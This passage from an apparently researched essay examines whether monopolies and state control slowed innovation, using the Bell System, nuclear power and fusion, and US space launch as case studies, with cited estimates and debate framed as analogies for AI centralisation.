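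*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes this episode as consistent with the replacement effect. The fit is loose, because an answering machine does not replace telephone calls and may even add to them, since people return the messages. The effect applies better to the alternative AT&T offered. From 1936 it let small businesses forward their calls to a distant switchboard, which it leased to answering services whose operators took messages. This was expensive for customers, and a cheap machine would have competed with it.

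AT&T also kept other companies' answering machines off its lines, and the FCC backed the ban. Morton writes in *Answering Machines* that Europeans used the machines widely while AT&T banned them in the United States. The Bell companies began leasing them to businesses in 1950, so the American delay was at least sixteen years. But few households would probably have bought one in the 1930s even without the ban, since demand grew strongly only in the mid-1970s, after prices had fallen. AT&T could stop research in its own laboratory and close its own network, but it could not stop research abroad. According to Wu, magnetic tape reached the United States mainly as an import from Germany.

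### Attachments from other companies

The ban on answering machines was part of a wider rule. AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, barred customers from attaching equipment the company had not supplied. AT&T argued that other companies' devices might damage the network and that one company had to be responsible for the whole system.

AT&T's ban on attaching outside devices to its telephones covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. It had no electrical connection to the line, but the FCC still sided with AT&T. In 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them and did not harm the public. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that let someone on a two-way radio talk over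 a telephone line.

AT&T wrote the ban, but the FCC gave it legal force for decades. Without that backing, the company would have had to defend the ban against each customer or manufacturer who challenged it.

The 1968 ruling did not open the market fully, because AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting another company's equipment. In 1974 the Department of Justice sued AT&T, alleging among other things that the Bell companies refused to connect equipment that Western Electric had not made. Western Electric still had 82% of the equipment market.

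### Mobile telephones and voice mail

Bell Labs conceived of the cellular telephone in 1947, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983. A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with its own low-power transmitter, so the same frequencies can carry different calls in different areas. Davis writes in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that the concept promised a thousandfold increase in the availability of mobile service, which until then only a small elite could get.

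The monopoly did not cause all 36 years of delay. A cellular network must pass a call from one transmitter to the next as the caller moves, and Bell Labs filed one of the defining patents on this only in 1970. It is unclear from the dates how much of the wait was technical, since Bell had little reason to solve the problem before the FCC made enough frequencies available. Davis says service began more than a decade after the first proposals, and attributes the delays to legal, regulatory and competitive pressures.

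The FCC bears much of the blame for that decade, because it decided who could use which frequencies. Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, call this central planning and argue that cellular service might have arrived years earlier without it. Licensing was also slow. The FCC reserved one of the two licences in each area for a company outside the local telephone business, and held hearings to choose among the applicants. There were 141 applications for these licences in the thirty largest markets alone, according to an FCC paper. Bell's monopoly probably lengthened the process indirectly, since the FCC had more reason to reserve a licence for outsiders when one company already controlled most telephone service.

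Kwerel and Williams report that Jeffrey Rohlfs and two colleagues estimated the delay cost the American economy more than $86 billion. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the economist Jerry Hausman put the cost to consumers at close to $100 billion, with more than $25 billion in a single year.

Hausman values a new service by how much more people would have paid for it than they did. To find this, he estimates how sales would fall as the price rose, up to the price at which nobody would buy. In the simplest version of his model, if a 1% price rise cuts sales by e%, this gain to consumers is total spending divided by e − 1.

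Hausman applies the method to voice mail, using sales in eighteen states between 1991 and 1994, and estimates e at 1.61. At that value, each dollar customers spent brought them about $1.64 of value on top of what they paid, or $1.27 billion in total in 1994. The result is very sensitive to e. At 1.3, which is within the margin of error, the gain would be about $3.33 for each dollar, and at 2.1 it would be 91 cents. A simpler regression on the same data gave 0.82, for which the formula gives no finite answer. Hausman rightly rejected that estimate because it ignores the effect of demand on price, but the range shows how much the result depends on guesses about demand at prices nobody ever charged.

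The cellular estimates are also uncertain because nobody knows what a mobile telephone would have cost in the 1970s. Electronics were more expensive then, so fewer people would have bought a mobile telephone, and an estimate that applied later demand to those years would be too high. The true cost of the delay could be well below $86 billion and still be very large.

Voice mail is the clearest case of the government stopping the monopoly from selling a new service. AT&T proposed it in the late 1970s. The FCC delayed its decision, then refused until 1986 to let the Bell companies combine voice mail with their other services. By then the settlement that broke up the Bell System barred the local companies from offering it. The court lifted this restriction in 1988, and the companies began selling voice mail the next year. The regulators and the court were trying to protect competition, whereas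 AT&T had blocked recorded messages in the 1930s to protect its telephone business.

Hausman points out that a company launching a breakfast cereal needs only to persuade shops to stock it, while a telephone company had to apply to the FCC and state regulators, and its rivals could object. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* tries to measure the effect of this process in Indiana. When the state replaced rate-of-return regulation with a lighter system, the telephone company created new services three times as fast, and the expected wait for approval almost disappeared. The company was much the same before and after, so its monopoly alone cannot explain the earlier slowness.

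### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for the company, and the government settled in January 1956 without breaking it up. The settlement barred Bell from any business outside telecommunications and made it license its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents were 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

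Watzinger and colleagues tested the effect on invention using Bell patents published before 1949, when the lawsuit began. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents held by others that had the same publication year, technical class and number of earlier citations. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate. From 1955, by which time the terms of the settlement were becoming known, they cited the Bell patents more often. The gap closed in 1960, around the time the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

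Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the roughly 0.115 times they would have without the settlement. The total number of patents also rose, so the extra citations probably don't just reflect companies citing Bell more readily once they no longer owed it royalties. In narrow fields where Bell had given up a patent, other companies' patenting grew by about 25% in the first five years compared with related fields, and kept growing after 1960.

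Most of the gain came from small, young companies and individual inventors, whose citations of Bell's patents rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had licences from Bell and were not covered by the free ones, did not cite the patents more than before. This makes it unlikely that the patents had become more useful for some unrelated reason.

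Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications. About 42% of the free patents were most likely to be used in telephone and telegraph equipment, the market the lawsuit was meant to open. But the Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other companies. A witness told Congress it was "rather a useless thing" to have permission to make equipment that nobody would buy. The 2020 version of the study confirms that the increase was lasting and limited to other industries.

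This result separates two ways Bell could have held back invention. In industries where it sold nothing, its patents were the obstacle, and licensing them for free solved that problem. In its own industry, its control over who could sell to telephone users mattered more. A government that shared a monopoly's knowledge but left its legal control of the market intact could expect the same result.

### The breakup of 1984

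The 1974 lawsuit ended in January 1982, when AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The separation took effect on 1 January 1984. The seven new regional companies had to treat all long-distance providers equally and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

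Watzinger and Schnitzer used the patent office's detailed classification to measure the effect on invention. They counted a technical field as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, which gave 232 fields. They compared these with 6,144 similar fields in which Bell had not been active. American patenting followed nearly the same trend in both groups during the 1970s. From 1982 to 1990, it was 19% higher in the telecommunications fields than expected from the comparison fields, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year.

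Companies other than Bell accounted for the increase, and about 63% of it came from companies that had held patents before 1981. Competitors with relevant skills already existed, and many had evidently been waiting for access to customers. The new patents also covered more kinds of technology. In the average telecommunications field, the number of subfields with at least one patent in a given year rose by 7%. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the Bell System had tried too few approaches, as one would expect if a single management chooses the designs.

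Other changes in the early 1980s could also have raised patenting, including software patents, new rules for data services and a new patent court. The increase was still 16% without software and data patents. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, so they were not just filing more patents for the same work. Some inventors, however, may have moved into telecommunications from the comparison fields, which would widen the gap between the two groups without adding as many inventions overall.

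The Bell companies themselves filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24%, than a comparison built from IBM, Kodak and General Electric. But they filed about 16 more a year of the patents that later inventors cited most, compared with an earlier average of about 42 a year. The president of Bell Labs told Fortune in 1989 that competition was turning laboratory ideas into products about 30% faster.

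### What Bell Labs did with the money

The case for the monopoly rests mostly on Bell Labs. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947, founded information theory in 1948, built solar cells in 1954 and did early work on the laser a few years later. In 1950 it employed 6,000 people. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1% of the national total. Work done there has won nine Nobel Prizes.

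Telephone users paid for much of this. Wu compares the monopoly's high prices to a tax that funded basic research, and rate-of-return regulation let AT&T recover the cost through its charges. A company in a competitive market would have struggled to justify hiring physicists with no particular product in mind, which fits Schumpeter's argument.

But security alone did not guarantee invention. The historian Leonard Reich, in *Industrial Research and the Pursuit of Corporate Security*, argues that fixed business and technical habits held back the telephone for its first quarter-century. That period includes the years when Bell's patents protected it from competitors, so the stagnation that Prewitt blames on competition after 1894 probably had other causes as well. Bell Labs also had military money. It worked on about a thousand projects during the Second World War and later ran Sandia, a nuclear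 weapons laboratory.

AT&T was generally quick to adopt what made its own network better or cheaper, and slow to adopt anything that might reduce calls or let customers buy from someone else. It improved its long-distance lines soon after gaining control of them and had built a line from coast to coast by 1914. The answering machine and the ban on attachments fit a common reading of this history, that the monopoly sped up research but slowed its use. An FCC investigation in 1934 also seems to support that reading, finding that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them.

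Bell did outstanding research in fields where the results could not hurt its business, but it halted work on magnetic recording. Evidence from the breakup also suggests that its control of the market had kept other companies from inventing in telecommunications. Nobody can say whether a competitive industry would have produced the transistor. But Bell Labs did work between 1982 and 1990 that later won four Nobel Prizes, so the breakup did not end its basic research, at least in the first few years.

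Watzinger and colleagues found that the transistor spread quickly partly because the government was suing Bell at the time. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. Bell licensed the transistor widely, and some of its researchers left to make transistors elsewhere. William Shockley, one of the inventors, started his own company in Palo Alto, and Moore traced the growth of Silicon Valley to that company.

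## Did state control slow nuclear power and fusion?

Congress created the American nuclear monopoly with a single law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, whereas Bell built up its monopoly over decades through patents and purchases. The act transferred the army's wartime bomb project to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Earlier that year, a government committee's Acheson-Lilienthal plan had proposed putting dangerous nuclear work everywhere under one international owner.

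Construction of nuclear power stations later stalled in the United States, and fusion has taken far longer than its pioneers hoped. People who expect a monopoly to slow AI sometimes cite both delays. The case that state control caused them is weak for nuclear power and somewhat stronger for fusion.

### What Congress reserved in 1946

The Act covered nuclear fuel, plants, inventions and information. The Commission owned all fissionable material, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release a great deal of energy in a chain reaction. Researchers and doctors could borrow it, but only in amounts too small for a bomb. Only the Commission could own plants that produced it, except for small research facilities.

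Congress barred private nuclear power stations indirectly, by forbidding the Commission to license any private use of atomic energy that produced fissionable material along the way. A uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium as it runs, so in practice only the Commission could own a power reactor, though it could sell spare energy to utilities. Before licensing other uses, the Commission had to report to Congress on their practical value and likely social effects, then give Congress ninety days in session to respond.

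Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and gave inventors sixty days to report new inventions to the Commission. Data on generating nuclear power stayed restricted until the Commission cleared it for publication.

Congress doesn't seem to have wanted to slow nuclear technology. It told the Commission to pay for private research, to distribute enough material for widespread independent work, and to refuse licences that might create a private monopoly. Congress also wrote that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian use, and that it expected to revise the law.

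### The closed years

Between 1946 and 1954, the Commission worked mainly on weapons. Its engineers also developed a submarine reactor with the navy and built an experimental reactor in Idaho that generated electricity in December 1951, but they built no power station for the public. The first large American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957, and the Commission owned its reactor.

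Governments controlled nuclear work everywhere in those years, so no other country shows what private companies would have done. The Soviet Union opened a small power plant at Obninsk in 1954. In 1956 Britain's state-run Atomic Energy Authority finished Calder Hall, the first full-scale nuclear station, on time and within budget, according to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey 2023). The United States was only a year or so behind Britain, which also had a state monopoly. Coal was cheap, and weapons programs got priority for enriched uranium, so private companies might not have built a station much sooner even if the law had allowed it. The American monopoly probably delayed nuclear power there by a few years at most.

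The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, and one of its stated purposes was to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses. The government owned the fuel until 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson signed a law allowing private ownership. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), Johnson called it the most significant change to the atomic energy laws since 1954. Government ownership of the fuel did not stop companies from building reactors, since a utility opened a large, privately financed station at Dresden, near Chicago, in 1960.

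Reactor orders rose soon after the 1964 law, but the new rule on fuel may have had little to do with it. Between 1964 and 1967, manufacturers sold complete "turnkey" plants at a fixed price and carried the risk of overruns themselves. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) note in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that utilities could infer little from the falling prices of these early plants about the cost of the larger reactors of the 1970s.

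### Why American reactor building stalled

American reactor orders peaked in 1973, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974. By then private companies had been free to own reactors for about twenty years, so the state monopoly cannot have been the direct cause of the decline. The main other explanations are slowing growth in demand, rising construction costs and safety regulation.

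American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell abruptly to well under half that rate after the 1973 oil crisis. A utility with 100 units of capacity that planned for 7% growth would expect to need about 97 more within ten years. At 2.5% growth it would need only 28, so it could cancel more than two thirds of its planned plants even if nothing had gone wrong with any of them.

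Delay also made reactors more expensive because utilities borrowed to build them. At 8% interest, a reactor that needs 500 of labour and materials costs about 634 by the time it opens if the spending is spread evenly over five years, and about 782 if it is spread over ten. A utility that expected slow growth in demand had good reason to stretch out construction, which raised the cost further.

Safety regulation added to both problems, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania power station. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which summarizes a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, reports that costs and building times rose steeply for plants under construction at the time of the accident. But the increases were uneven. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the last reactors of that generation,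 took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars.

Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, but note that 40% of American cancellations came before it. Weak demand and high costs were therefore already hurting the industry, and stricter regulation made things worse. The state was regulating private owners, so the American stall is better evidence about the effects of regulation than about those of a state monopoly.

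The monopoly may still have had a lasting effect on reactor design. Most American companies built water-cooled reactors, a type the navy and the Commission had already paid to develop for submarines. Other designs started with much less money and experience. Some might have been cheaper in the long run, but nobody built enough of them to find out.

### Two state monopolies: Britain and France

In Britain, the Atomic Energy Authority designed the reactors, and the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned electricity supplier for England and Wales, bought them. Kelsey reports that the Authority had more than 41,000 employees in the early 1960s and received about a third of the government's spending on civil research. In 1965 the two bodies compared bids for a new station, Dungeness B, and concluded that the Authority's own advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) would be cheaper than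 American water-cooled designs. The government then chose the AGR for an 8,000-megawatt programme.

The designer had helped to judge its own reactor, and outsiders could not check the result. Kelsey found in government archives that the Generating Board had refused to give the Ministry of Power's scientific advisers the information they needed to compare the designs. Some ministry officials feared that the pressure vessel, which encloses the reactor, was essentially unfinished and that redesigning it could be very expensive. Treasury officials suspected that the assessment was biased, but they did not know about these fears and thought they lacked the expertise to object. When they raised doubts anyway, the Chancellor, James Callaghan, replied that disrupting the programme might damage exports, though Britain never exported an AGR.

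Dungeness B, a British advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) station, was due to open in 1970. In March 1982 a minister told Parliament that it would probably supply power that summer. Its estimated cost had risen from £106 million to £570 million, or £260 million at 1965 prices, about two and a half times the original figure (Hansard, 1982). In December ministers postponed the opening to 1983 (Hansard, 1982). But the state buyer, the Generating Board, had started another AGR station, Hinkley Point B, in 1967 and finished it in 1976, so neither the reactor type nor state buying can fully explain why Dungeness B took seventeen years.

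In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had advised the Treasury, made the best-known attack on the programme, calling the AGR and the supersonic airliner Concorde two of the three worst civil investment decisions "in the history of mankind". He argued that state engineers had too much control over the advice ministers received, and that civil service habits kept critics in different departments from learning of one another's doubts. Kelsey's archival work largely supports this, but he disputes Henderson's view that officials learned nothing, because the government cut both programmes back in the 1970s.

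Henderson's estimate of the money lost is less secure. He put it at no more than £2.1 billion for the AGR by comparing the AGR with American water-cooled reactors at the prices people expected at the time. In Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, the physicist Richard Jones points out that Britain later built a water-cooled reactor, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. On Henderson's figures it should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion, also about two and a half times the expected cost. Britain would therefore probably have overrun badly with the American design as well. However, Sizewell B was the only reactor of its kind in Britain, and a series might have become cheaper.

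France also had a single state-owned electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), and a state nuclear research body, the CEA. The country had developed its own gas-cooled reactors but dropped them in 1969 in favour of an American design, which French industry built under licence from Westinghouse. In 1974, after the oil crisis, the government greatly expanded the programme. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, calls the result the most successful expansion of a complex, expensive technology in the recent history of industrialised countries. France built 58 reactors, which eventually supplied almost 80% of its electricity. The average reactor took 76 months to build, compared with 108 in a large American sample.

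France's EDF repeated a proven design many times, employed thousands of engineers and managed construction itself. Britain scaled up a prototype of about 30 megawatts to reactors of 600 megawatts. Three private consortia built the early British stations, each to its own version of the design, so they could not learn much from one another. The consortium building Dungeness B had collapsed by 1970. EDF was strong enough to resist the CEA's researchers, whereas Britain's Generating Board endorsed the Atomic Energy Authority's reactor.

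French performance got worse once EDF moved away from the standard design, as Grubler's figures for each series of reactors show:

| Series | Number | Construction period | Average building time | Cost per kilowatt, in 1998 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0, 900 MW, Westinghouse licence | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 months | 4,900 |
| CP1, 900 MW | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 months | 5,500 |
| CP2, 900 MW | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 months | 6,500 |
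| P4, 1,300 MW, Westinghouse licence | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 months | 6,900 |
| P′4, 1,300 MW, modified in France | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 months | 8,400 |
| N4, 1,500 MW, new French design | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 |

Grubler attributes the rising costs mainly to these design changes. EDF wanted larger units, manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the CEA wanted technological leadership. He thinks safety improvements played only a small part. France had also built too much capacity by 1981, and it stretched out later projects partly to keep skilled workers employed. A private utility facing weak demand would probably have cancelled those projects.

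The French monopoly therefore sped up deployment by settling on a design that others had invented. Building slowed when the state tried to innovate. Dungeness B fits this pattern, since the British state chose a new design and immediately tried to build it at full size. A monopoly seems to do best when it copies something that already works, as Frey argued about state planning in general.

### Do reactors always become more expensive?

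In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler described the French programme as "negative learning by doing", meaning that costs rose with experience. EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so he modelled it from the programme's yearly spending and construction dates. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, the economists Lina Escobar-Rangel and François Lévêque redid the analysis with figures from the French national auditor. They found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase, and that costs fell with experience when EDF repeated reactors of the same size and type.

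Koomey and colleagues, who include Grubler, reply that the auditor's figures are too low. The auditor left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs and cut the interest paid during construction from €23 billion to €13 billion. The total cost is still in dispute, but both sides agree that the later and larger reactors cost more and that standardisation helped.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built, and concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive over time. They found that costs fell most clearly in South Korea, where a single utility owns, designs and builds the reactors. The study's figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Koomey and colleagues object that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay, and that the South Korean figures came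 from the utility and were not independently audited.

China is a more recent example. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that China had halved its nuclear construction costs over the past two decades and then kept them stable. At the end of 2025 China was building 26 reactors and the United States none (Aris 2025, *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall*). Several large state-owned companies build China's reactors, so the state controls the industry without a single monopoly.

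These comparisons are imperfect because the countries also differ in wages, safety rules and growth in demand. But France, South Korea and China did better under state ownership than the United States, which suggests that state ownership by itself does not slow the building of reactors. Stable rules, repeated designs and a buyer with enough engineers of its own seem to matter more than whether that buyer is public or private.

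### Fusion

Nuclear power stations split heavy atoms. Fusion joins light ones, which requires heating a gas of charged particles, called a plasma, to more than a hundred million degrees. Magnetic fields can hold the plasma away from the walls of the machine. Public laboratories have done most of the work since the 1950s, though no law stopped American companies from trying after the government declassified the subject in 1958. The concern is that governments controlled most of the funding, because few others would pay for such expensive experiments.

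In the 1960s, American laboratories tried several fusion designs, including stellarators at Princeton, which hold the plasma in a ring with twisted external magnets, and magnetic mirrors at Livermore, which are open tubes with stronger fields at the ends. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that drives a current through the plasma itself. A British team took its own measuring equipment to Moscow and confirmed the result in 1969. Princeton soon converted its main stellarator into a tokamak, and most of the money then went to tokamaks.

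The clearest American casualty was the mirror programme. Livermore spent about $370 million on a large mirror machine, finished it in February 1986 and never switched it on, because the government withdrew its operating funds. Governments later pooled much of their fusion effort in ITER, an enormous tokamak in southern France. Its seven partners signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start operating in about ten years. In 2024 ITER's managers scheduled the start of research for 2034.

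In the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, Wentworth used fusion as his main example of centralisation slowing a technology. On his account, researchers were learning quickly from many projects in the 1960s until one group won the funding. That group had worked out how a tokamak's performance improved with size, and argued for one big machine instead of many small ones. Wentworth thinks that far better designs probably exist that don't need such scale, and that nobody discovered them because the money went elsewhere. He does not count the atomic bomb project as a similar case, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before the government paid for it.

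Another reader replied that consolidation more likely happened because fusion is hard. In this reader's view, recent advances in magnets, materials, electronics and manufacturing made today's private fusion companies possible, and nobody could have built their machines in the 1960s.

Physics partly supports this reply. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. Doubling the field gives sixteen times the power, so a tokamak with stronger magnets can be much smaller and cheaper. The materials for such magnets, ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures, date from 1986, but manufacturers could not make them into long, strong tapes until around 2010. A supporter of Wentworth's position said that researchers could have tried them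 in tokamaks in the 1990s and learned something useful. They might have, but not with magnets as strong as those companies use now.

Stronger magnets do not explain why companies that chose other designs started when they did. The same supporter estimated that these are about half of the fusion companies founded this century, and that many of them use ideas from the 1960s. If they had all been waiting for one new technology, they should all use it, but they rely on different advances that arrived at different times. Better computers don't explain the timing either, since computers have improved steadily for decades. The simplest explanation for so many companies starting at once is that investors became willing to fund them, which suggests that some of these experiments could have been done earlier.

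Wentworth's account also leaves out budget cuts. American spending on magnetic fusion fell in the second half of the 1980s, when oil was cheap again. Officials had to stop something, and they kept the tokamak because it had the best results. With a larger budget, the same central managers might have kept the mirror machine running. Competing laboratories would also have had to close some experiments if their combined budget had been cut as much.

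The tokamak did not drive out every other design either. Germany opened a large stellarator in 2015, and the United States kept paying for laser fusion, mainly because it helps maintain nuclear weapons. In December 2022 Livermore's lasers produced more fusion energy than they had delivered to the target, which no magnetic machine had done. Some parallel paths stayed open because governments had different aims. But no government supported all the abandoned designs at a scale that would have tested them properly, so the survival of two alternatives is only weak evidence against Wentworth.

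By mid-2025, more than fifty private companies had raised nearly $10 billion for fusion. The best funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, was building a compact tokamak in Massachusetts with the new magnets. Helion had agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Its approach uses magnets to squeeze two rings of plasma together in short pulses. By the start of 2026, no private company had obtained more energy from a plasma than it put in.

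The companies' results may help settle the dispute. If only the tokamaks with strong magnets succeed, the main thing fusion lacked was probably better materials, and the officials who backed tokamaks chose well. If a small machine based on a neglected design from the 1960s works, Wentworth will have a much stronger case that consolidation delayed fusion by decades.

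## Did government launch monopolies slow access to space?

Private companies have already beaten governments at space launch, though not yet at fusion. SpaceX, a private company, made 95% of American launches in 2024, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Reigniting Rocket Competition* (2025). Before SpaceX, the US government had twice come to rely on a single supplier, first its own Space Shuttle in the early 1980s and then, from 2006, United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. No law gave either the whole market, but the government bought most launches, so its choices largely decided which rockets survived.

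### One vehicle for every payload

When NASA announced the Shuttle in 1972, it promised flights as often as once a week for as little as $20 million each, according to SpaceNews. The Shuttle would be reusable, unlike the older Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets. American Spacecraft's *More, Better, Cheaper*, which argues for replacing those rockets, projects more than fifty flights a year at one third to two thirds of their cost.

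The Shuttle would save money only if it flew often. GAO's *Analysis of Cost Estimates for the Space Shuttle and Two Alternate Programs* compares two of NASA's estimates. In March 1972 NASA planned 581 flights and expected them to cost $43.1 billion with the Shuttle, against $48.3 billion with existing rockets. A year later it planned 779 flights, and the expected saving rose from about $5 billion to $16 billion. On these figures, each of the 198 extra flights would cost about $36 million by Shuttle and $90 million by rocket. Extra Shuttle flights looked cheap because most of the Shuttle's costs, such as its development, fleet and ground staff, stayed the same however often it flew.

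NASA also sold launches to foreign governments and private companies. Hanushek (1985), of the Congressional Budget Office, told Congress that in 1977 NASA had set the price at $38 million a flight in 1982 dollars, which was meant to cover operations and the building of the Shuttles. NASA was to charge $71 million from 1986. He put the full cost at $150 million a flight if NASA flew 24 times a year, and $258 million if it flew 12 times. These figures imply fixed costs of about $2.6 billion a year plus $42 million for each flight. At the nine flights NASA managed in 1985, the full cost would have been about $330 million a flight.

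The low price had an economic rationale, because once the government had paid for the Shuttle, it gained from any customer who covered the $42 million that an extra flight cost. Private rocket companies could not match that price because they also had to recover their fixed costs. According to *Resources*, the magazine of a Washington research institute, subsidies covered between half and three quarters of the true cost of a Shuttle flight, and the rocket assembly lines had virtually closed by the time of the *Challenger* accident.

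In July 1982, President Ronald Reagan made the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian government missions. The Air Force, whose requirements had helped shape the Shuttle, soon wanted a backup, and by 1985 it had begun to order ten large Titan rockets. The government still planned to let the Atlas and Delta lines close.

### What the *Challenger* accident exposed

The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. According to *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke put its average cost at $1.2 billion a flight during its operating years, or $1.5 billion including development, in 2010 dollars. The $20 million a flight promised in 1972 would be roughly $100 million in 2010 dollars, less than a tenth of even the lower figure.

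On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nine flights a year had already strained the programme, which probably could not have made the 15 flights planned for 1986. NASA had received only about two thirds of the spare parts it needed for 12 flights a year. Technicians had taken 45 of some 300 required parts from other Shuttles to prepare *Challenger*. The two training simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year.

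The commission traced part of this pressure to NASA's commitments to its customers, although it found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch. Serving every kind of customer with a few vehicles also made the schedule easy to disrupt. When one company asked to postpone its satellite by about three months, NASA had to change major payloads on four flights.

After the accident, customers had almost no other way to launch their payloads. A Titan exploded in April 1986 and a Delta failed in May. The Congressional Budget Office judged in *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) that the United States would have virtually no launch capacity until 1989, partly because new rockets took 24 to 36 months to build. It estimated the backlog for 1986 to 1988 at about 60 Shuttle loads based on official forecasts, or 28 based on past trends. The lower figure is more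 credible because NASA and the military had consistently overestimated demand. Even 28 loads equaled nearly four years of launches at the average rate since 1970.

### Private rockets and Ariane

The US government had begun to open the launch market before the Challenger accident. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 set up a licensing system for private launches, but a licence was of little use while NASA sold flights below cost. Hanushek thought private American rockets would have little chance of competing even if NASA charged $76 million. In 1986 Reagan removed most commercial satellites from the Shuttle, partly to give private rocket companies some business.

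By then, many commercial customers had a European alternative. In 1971 the United States had hesitated to launch Symphonie, a European communications satellite, because it would compete with Intelsat, an international satellite network that Washington had agreed to support and whose monopoly it was trying to protect. The Congressional Budget Office says this prompted Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane. Until 1983 the United States had launched every satellite for paying customers in the non-communist world, and Ariane helped end that monopoly. Arianespace, the company that sold Ariane flights, aimed for a third of the market and was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites by the 1990s.

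### United Launch Alliance

In 1995 the Department of Defense began a programme to develop cheaper rockets for military and intelligence satellites. Chaplain (2014), in *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that the department had meant to choose one contractor but kept two because forecasts showed enough commercial business for both. Boeing built the Delta IV and Lockheed Martin the Atlas V. That business never came, and in 2005 the companies proposed to merge their launch operations.

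Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, opposed the merger. Writing for them, Moiseyev (2006) said the venture "unambiguously will create a monopoly" and expected higher prices and less innovation. The government could buy only from American companies with a record of success, so a newcomer would need many years to compete. The Department of Defense replied that the merger would make launches more reliable, and the FTC (2006) allowed it by five votes to none, with conditions. ULA began work in December 2006. It was close to a regulated monopoly, though for years the government supervised its costs poorly.

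GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2011) reports that officials did not require certified cost data from 104 of Boeing's subcontractors, with orders totalling more than $1.4 billion. In 2007 the Department of Defense moved the programme into a phase with fewer reporting requirements. By 2010 department officials were predicting that costs would rise at an unsustainable rate.

The best-known figure for that rise is misleading. The programme's estimated total cost grew by $35.7 billion to $70 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO*, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* reports that about $22 billion of one year's growth came from a decision to buy 60 more boosters. A better measure is the Air Force's budget for a steady average of six launches a year, which grew by 60% between 2011 and 2014, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. NASA's average price per launch also roughly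 doubled, from $103 million before the merger to $205 million under ULA, according to an Ars Technica analysis cited by Space Explored (2025). Part of that increase probably reflects a move from the small Delta II to larger rockets.

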